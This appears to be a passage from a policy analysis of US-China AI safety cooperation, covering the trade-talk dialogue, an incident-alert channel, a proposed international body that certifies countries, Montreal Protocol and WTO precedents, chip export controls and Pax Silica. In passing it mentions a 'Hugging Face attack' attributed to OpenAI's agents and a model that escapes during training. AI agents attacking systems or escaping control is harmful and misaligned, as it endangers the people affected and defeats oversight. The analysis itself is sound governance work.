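Some reports went further, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which says the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. There are good reasons to doubt that this was a separate agreement. Bessent, who had a strong incentive to claim one, spoke of human involvement in military decisions, not guardrails for developers. In Shenzhen that same day, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). BigGo Finance also reports that the two sides agreed to maintain their tariff truce, whereas Reuters expected them to decide on it in December. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the military understanding, or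 of a general wish to keep AI safe.

It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue has met since September. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments still had not announced a separate date for the November session. On 24 November, a caption to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced one since then. Either they count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, or they missed the first date they set.

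| Subject | Position in early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments confirm it; trade officials held one session in September | A schedule, a published agenda, a technical team |
| Incident-alert channel | Both governments have agreed to set it up | A starting date, staff, a threshold, a duty to report |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects it; China has not listed it | Agreement on what to share and who would share it |
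| Human control of military AI | Bessent announced it; Xi has called for human control of AI in general | A published text, definitions, any way to check |
| "Minimum guardrails" | A press report | Confirmation that the agreement exists |

Of the five tasks that make up AI safety cooperation, the talks have made real progress only on incident alerts. Exchanging testing methods would help with a second, although each side would still test its own models and decide for itself how to respond to the results. The two governments have announced nothing on common risk thresholds, verification or limits on development.

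### Could AI rules change what tariffs could not?

Governments could arguably use trade talks to change how companies behave by agreeing on AI rules, even though tariffs have been bad at this. A tariff applies to goods from a whole country. A company can respond by raising its prices, assembling the goods elsewhere or asking its government to retaliate, and none of these changes the conduct that led to the tariff. In 2025, China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. An AI rule could address the conduct directly, for instance by requiring a test before release. It would also apply to only a few developers, which are well known to their governments.

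According to Now Finance, Bessent blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management rather than on its agents, and said that laboratories are accountable for what they do and can slow down at any time. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the US and China to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. For example, each government could require the same tests under its own law without having to inspect the other's companies.

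The argument is right about the number of companies, but it depends on governments wanting to regulate them. Trump said in September that new guardrails might endanger American leadership in AI. A government can impose a tariff on foreign companies without restricting its own, but an agreed AI rule would require it to restrain companies it is proud of and to trust that its rival was doing the same, with no agreed way to check. Tariffs may still help, since they can put pressure on the government that has to make the rule, even if not on the developer.

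### A working channel that depends on a tariff truce

The best argument for the trade talks is that they got the two governments to discuss AI when no other official channel was doing so. The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office. In 2026 the trade teams held an AI session four months after the presidents asked for one, and the presidents approved the alert channel less than a week after Bessent proposed it. No trade agreement moves that fast, but the two governments could do so only because they left out the difficult details.

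The officials' rank helped. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that in both countries the people who know most about testing AI models often lack political authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. Unlike laboratory scientists, Vice Premier He and Bessent can get a decision from their presidents. They also have many reasons to keep meeting. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that regular working-level contacts could make relations more stable and less dependent on the two leaders.

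But the same paper shows why trade officials cannot do the job alone. It lists the US Treasury and eight other agencies and offices that could contribute, including CAISI and the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or negotiating about them. If the Treasury received a technical alert, its officials would have to find someone who could explain it. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. China has a similar problem in a different form.

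The dialogue also depends on a truce that has repeatedly come close to expiring. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the tariff truce was due to end on 10 November and that the two governments extended it only to 10 January 2027. They expect to decide what comes next when Trump and Xi meet in mid-December at the G20 summit near Miami. They have not finished cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side. If the truce collapsed, the officials in charge of the AI dialogue would be busy with a tariff war against each other. An alert channel would be most useful then, because a government is more likely to mistake an accident for an attack when relations are bad.

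US-China talks on AI have gone ahead once despite new trade restrictions. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xi neither cancelled the meeting nor refused to discuss AI, which may have been easier because the negotiators had kept chip controls out of the AI talks. Still, this is only one case, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal to strain relations further. The US suspended its technology deal with the UK, a close ally, over much smaller disputes.

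Trade talks therefore look like a good place for rivals to start cooperating on AI safety, but relying on them for long looks risky. The two governments could reduce the risk with little effort by putting the alert channel into a separate short text that sets a threshold, names contacts on duty at all hours and commits both sides to keeping the channel open whatever happens to tariffs. Technical staff could then run the channel and practise with invented incidents. Chinese experts have suggested similar steps. *China US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, quotes a Tsinghua scholar who considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" but supports technical exchanges on safety evaluation and exercises based on AI risk scenarios.

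China may be open to moving the dialogue away from trade officials. Its commerce ministry placed the September session under the trade mechanism, but its foreign ministry had announced the talks in May as a dialogue between governments. A Chinese spokesperson used that broader description again days after the Washington summit, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither side has said that the dialogue must stay with trade officials, and they could move it at the Miami meeting, before the truce runs out.

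## Could trade restrictions enforce a safety agreement made in another forum?

Governments could also keep AI safety rules out of trade agreements and use trade restrictions only to enforce them. A specialist body would write the rules and check compliance, and the governments that comply would restrict trade with those that don't. No trade panel would have to decide whether a safety test was good enough or put a monetary value on a catastrophe. Governments used trade restrictions this way to protect the ozone layer. But AI models are harder to stop at a border than goods such as refrigerators, and the countries a safety agreement needs most are also the ones that could most easily withstand trade restrictions if they stayed out.

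### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a new International AI Organization (IAIO). Their plan has five steps.

1. The IAIO sets minimum standards with national regulators. For example, governments might have to license frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
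2. Each government puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies. A government without enough experts can ask the IAIO to do the monitoring.
3. The IAIO audits the country as a whole. If the laws meet the standards and the regulator can enforce them, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips and models.
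5. In the strong version, a country must write these bans into its own law before the IAIO certifies it.

Because the IAIO would certify countries, its staff would not need to enter the most advanced laboratories. American and Chinese regulators, for example, would each inspect their own country's developers, so fewer secrets would cross borders. But the IAIO would depend on regulators who may want to protect their own companies.

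The fifth step addresses a common problem with sanctions. Because they also hurt the government that imposes them, each government would rather leave them to others. If the bans are already law everywhere, they apply as soon as a country loses its certificate, and a government that wants to spare a friendly country has to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would find this version harder to agree on. It would also be fragile, because if one large market left, that could lead others to drop their bans.

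The IAIO could withdraw a certificate soon after a failed audit, whereas a WTO complainant usually waits years for permission to retaliate. The IAIO's auditors would also look for problems before anyone complained.

Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It can't impose penalties itself, but the US can ban a country's airlines if the country doesn't meet the agency's standards, and China and the EU have related policies. This gives governments a strong reason to fix their oversight if their airlines want to fly to those markets.

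The proposal's other main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

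The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main precedent for using trade restrictions to get countries to join a treaty. It required governments to phase down chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and selling them to everyone else, so the protocol restricted trade between members and non-members in stages.

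| Starting date | Restriction on trade with non-members |
|---|---|
| 1990 | No imports of CFCs or halons, which are used in fire extinguishers |
| 1993 | No exports of these chemicals |
| 1993 | No imports of listed products that contain them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners |
| Never: members judged it unfeasible in 1993 | No imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs |

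A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's targets, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct rather than its membership. The protocol also could not take effect until at least 11 governments, representing two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. The first members therefore would not have to restrict trade with most of the world market by themselves.

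By 2009 every member of the UN had joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade restrictions probably helped. South Korea, for example, exported many products that used CFCs, and it joined in 1992, shortly before the trade ban on such products began. The economist Scott Barrett gives the restrictions much of the credit for the protocol's success.

But countries had other reasons to join. In 1990 the members set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China and India, which had pressed for such help, joined in 1991 and 1992. Developing countries also got extra time to make their cuts, and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market. Every country eventually joined, so researchers have no comparison group that faced the trade restrictions but received no money. Members also seldom had to carry out the threat, so its effect hardly shows up in trade figures.

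### When would a country join?

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the first group matters. Suppose a state gains 3 from lax AI rules, perhaps because its companies can release models sooner, but loses 10 times the members' share of world trade if it stays outside the agreement. The state is better off joining once members hold more than 30% of world trade, since staying out would lose it 2 when they hold 20% and 4 when they hold 40%.

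If many states face the same choice, 30% is also a tipping point. A group with 25% attracts nobody, and its members would do better by leaving, while a group with 35% attracts another state, whose joining raises the penalty for everyone still outside. An AI agreement could copy Montreal's safeguard and take effect only once its members held, say, 40% of world trade.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions.

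| Situation | When the state joins | Share of world trade members need |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 × share is more than 3 | Over 30% |
| Members also pay the state 1 to join | 10 × share + 1 is more than 3 | Over 20% |
| A large home market halves the state's loss | 5 × share is more than 3 | Over 60% |
| The state has a large home market and gains 6 from lax rules | 5 × share is more than 6 | Over 120%, which is impossible |

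The last row resembles the position of a leading AI power. Its companies can earn a great deal at home, and it may believe that lax rules help it stay ahead of a rival. Even a ban by every other country would not change its decision.

A state could also use retaliation to avoid having to join. Suppose members hold 40% of world trade, so the state in the basic case should join. It threatens high tariffs on a few members that depend on its market. If members with 15% of world trade drop their bans, the remaining group holds only 25%, and the state can stay out at a cost of 2.5. The state only needs to pressure enough members to bring the group's share of trade below the tipping point. The strong version of the IAIO proposal makes this harder, because a member that drops its ban would lose its own certificate and face bans from the others.

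### Would an import ban be legal?

If the excluded country belonged to the WTO, it could challenge the import ban there and could probably show a breach. WTO rules forbid most import bans on goods. Accepting cars from certified countries while refusing similar ones from others would also breach the most-favoured-nation rule. That rule also applies to AI sold as an online service, and a complete ban on the service can breach a promise to open that market to foreign companies. The case would therefore depend on whether the ban qualified for an exception to these rules.

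In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that their proposed restrictions are compatible with trade law. They rely mainly on the exceptions for life and health and for security, and on WTO rules that favour measures based on international standards. This seems optimistic, because the rules on standards cover only goods. A dispute panel would also expect the body that set the standards to be open to every WTO member, so a small club of allies could not easily use those rules.

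To use the health exception, governments must show that the ban is "necessary". A panel would consider four things: how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Preventing mass deaths would easily qualify as important. The fourth point is more difficult, because the excluded country could offer to let members test its models on arrival. Members could reply that a test on arrival would not protect them from a model that escapes during training abroad. This is a good argument for refusing untested AI services, but a weaker one for refusing a car whose engineers used an untested model, since the car is no more dangerous than any other.

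The closest WTO case is *US–Shrimp*. The US banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a country could in principle restrict imports because of how foreigners caught the shrimp, but it ruled against the way the US had applied the ban.

The US had made other countries adopt essentially the same programme as its own, even where their conditions differed. It had negotiated seriously with some governments but not with the four that complained, and had given some countries three years to adapt and others only four months. Countries that failed certification had no proper chance to be heard. The US had also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The US then changed its guidelines to accept programmes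 of comparable effectiveness and made serious efforts to negotiate with the other countries. When Malaysia complained again, the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure in 2001, although the negotiations had not yet produced an agreement.

The IAIO could meet most of these conditions by inviting every government to the talks, accepting different national systems that work equally well, and giving reasons for refusing a certificate. But an AI ban would be harder to defend than the ban in *US–Shrimp* for two reasons. The US relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, which requires only that a measure "relate to" conservation, while an AI ban would have to pass the stricter test of necessity. The turtles also migrated through American waters, which gave the US a clear connection to the problem. Members of an AI agreement could point to models that attack computers across borders,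 but they would have to explain how a particular ban reduced that danger.

Governments might also invoke the security exception, though the outcome of a WTO case would be uncertain. A safer solution would be a waiver, by which WTO members formally suspend a rule. In 2003 they granted one for the Kimberley Process, which bans trade in rough diamonds with countries outside its certification scheme to keep rebel groups from using the diamonds to finance wars. But in practice waivers depend on consensus, so the US or China could block one for AI.

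The legal risk comes mainly from the countries the bans are meant to pressure. It is smaller among countries that sign the safety agreement, because they can accept the bans in advance.

### How would customs officers find the AI?

Many products will soon be made using AI in some way. An engineer may use one model to design a car's brakes and another to write its software, while an accountant at the same company uses a third. Inspecting the finished car would not reliably show which models they used. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem with electronics cleaned with CFCs, and they gave up on banning those products. A ban on all goods made with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain would be at least as hard to enforce.

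Governments could ask for records instead. Trager and colleagues describe how forestry certifiers follow wood through the supply chain because certified and uncertified wood look the same. Governments could similarly require exporters to declare which AI models they used, and fine them for false declarations. That might work for a car's driving software, which the manufacturer has to document anyway. It would be much less reliable for an email or a sketch that someone made with AI two years earlier.

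A country-wide ban would be easier to enforce, because customs officers could refuse all cars from an uncertified country without checking how each was designed. But the US lost the first shrimp case partly because it refused properly caught shrimp from uncertified countries. A government that chose a country-wide ban because it could not enforce a more precise one might therefore be unable to defend the ban at the WTO.

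The most workable ban would cover only AI models and services, and products that run an uncertified model, such as robots, but it would also be a weaker penalty. In the illustration, if this ban cost the excluded state 4 times the members' share of world trade instead of 10 times, members would need more than 75% of world trade instead of 30%.

### Model weights don't pass through customs

A company can send a model's weights abroad over the internet in minutes, and foreign customers can use the model without receiving the weights. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they expect that governments will need better export controls for it.

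For paid services, members could act through companies they can regulate, forbidding cloud providers to host an uncertified model, app stores to offer it and banks to process payments for it. Most large businesses would comply, and the developer would lose much of its foreign income. Governments fight money laundering in a similar way, by relying on banks to check their customers.

A trade ban would do little about a developer that publishes its model's weights for free. The developer may have no foreign sales to lose, and a ban would not remove copies already downloaded. Governments would have to stop the developer from training or publishing the model, which would depend on the country that refused to join the agreement.

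The IAIO proposal also leaves out models that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. A ban on AI imports would not affect a secret military project, although a broader ban on a country's goods could hurt its economy.

### Who can afford to stay out?

The US and China have large home markets, strong AI companies and many ways to retaliate. If Europe, Japan and the UK banned American models, their own businesses and hospitals would lose some of the best AI available. A ban could easily hurt the agreement's members more than the country they were trying to influence.

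Supporters of a ban can reply that companies would lobby their governments to comply. A developer that expected to lose its customers in Europe and Japan might ask Washington for a competent regulator and an IAIO certificate, especially if its home rules already required similar tests. This argument is fairly strong if the agreement requires testing, but weak if it halts frontier development, because no foreign market would be worth as much to a developer as permission to keep building better models.

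The precedents give little reason to think that trade restrictions could force a great power to join. The US was the largest producer of CFCs and helped lead the Montreal negotiations. It also enforces aviation standards against other countries, and it helped found the Financial Action Task Force. In each case the strongest countries mostly belonged to the system and put pressure on smaller ones. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers agreed much more closely about aviation and nuclear weapons than they do about AI.

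A ban would therefore be more useful after the US and China had reached a safety agreement than as a way to get one. Their developers might then be tempted to move to a country with lax rules. That country would probably have a small home market and depend on foreign customers, cloud companies and chips, so the threat of exclusion could be very effective.

### Chip controls as a penalty

Export controls on advanced chips avoid several problems with an import ban. Customs officers can stop chips at a border, and developers need chips to train a model. Withholding them can therefore prevent a dangerous model from being built, whereas an import ban can only keep it out of some markets. Export controls also affect military laboratories and developers that sell nothing abroad. A small group could impose the penalty, because its share of the chip supply would matter more than its share of world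 trade.

Chip controls have their own weaknesses. They don't remove the chips a country already has, and it may smuggle in more or rent computing power from data centres abroad. A country that expects to lose access also has a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, which would make later threats less effective. Export bans can breach WTO rules, so governments would need the same exceptions as for an import ban. Chip controls would also put little pressure on the US, whose companies design most advanced AI chips.

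The US already restricts chip sales to China, but China cannot earn the chips by making its AI safer. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg gave commercial and strategic reasons for approving some exports of Nvidia AI chips to China, arguing that the US needed both innovation and wide use of its technology. To use chip restrictions as a safety penalty, governments would have to promise that a country could buy chips once it had tested its models and passed an audit. However, Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. China would then have little reason to accept the audits, because it could accept them and still get no chips.

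Chip controls could help enforce a safety agreement between the US and China only if both sides separated the controls from their wider rivalry. The two governments have so far kept the controls out of their AI talks, so they have not used the most obvious reward for safety, which is easing those controls.

### A supply-chain accord aimed at a rival

Governments are also building new ways to control the AI supply chain. On 15 November 2026, the US and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. Some early reports counted only nine signatories in total, including one by the Korean news site iNews24 that left out Singapore.

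The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative that the US started in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. The signatories promise to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications, and sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also plan five working groups.

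Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration creates no immediate trade restrictions. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national rules, so any trade leverage would depend on what each government does later. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the text does not name China, although it addresses economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers, all common American complaints about China. Chinese state media took the declaration as aimed at China. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

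The declaration is meant to keep technology away from hostile actors, not to make the signatories' own models safer. One working group will deal with the security and resilience of AI and could take up dangerous capabilities, but the published accounts of the declaration describe no duty to test a model, report an incident or limit development. Another group will work on "pro-innovation" policy.

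Nearly three dozen countries signed an earlier Pax Silica declaration committing them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). When the US launched it in June, Helberg said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft American letter warning 35 signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. Under the IAIO proposal, by contrast, any country could gain access by meeting the safety standards, regardless of its allies.

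Pax Silica shows that governments can quickly assemble a large group around the AI supply chain. By the summer of 2026 it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics call it non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the US, and note that Canada and Mexico are missing. Members could still use the group for AI safety if they agreed to test their own frontier models and offered easier chip access to any country that did the same.

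One of its projects might also help with verification. The US has proposed a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that would use cryptographic records to confirm what is in sensitive shipments and give trusted cargo faster treatment. It has offered up to $50 million, but as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money. A safety agreement would need similar records to count advanced chips and track where they went, and Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry that gives each chip its own number. But China would also have to trust the records, and it is unlikely to trust a system its main rival built to keep technology out of hostile hands.
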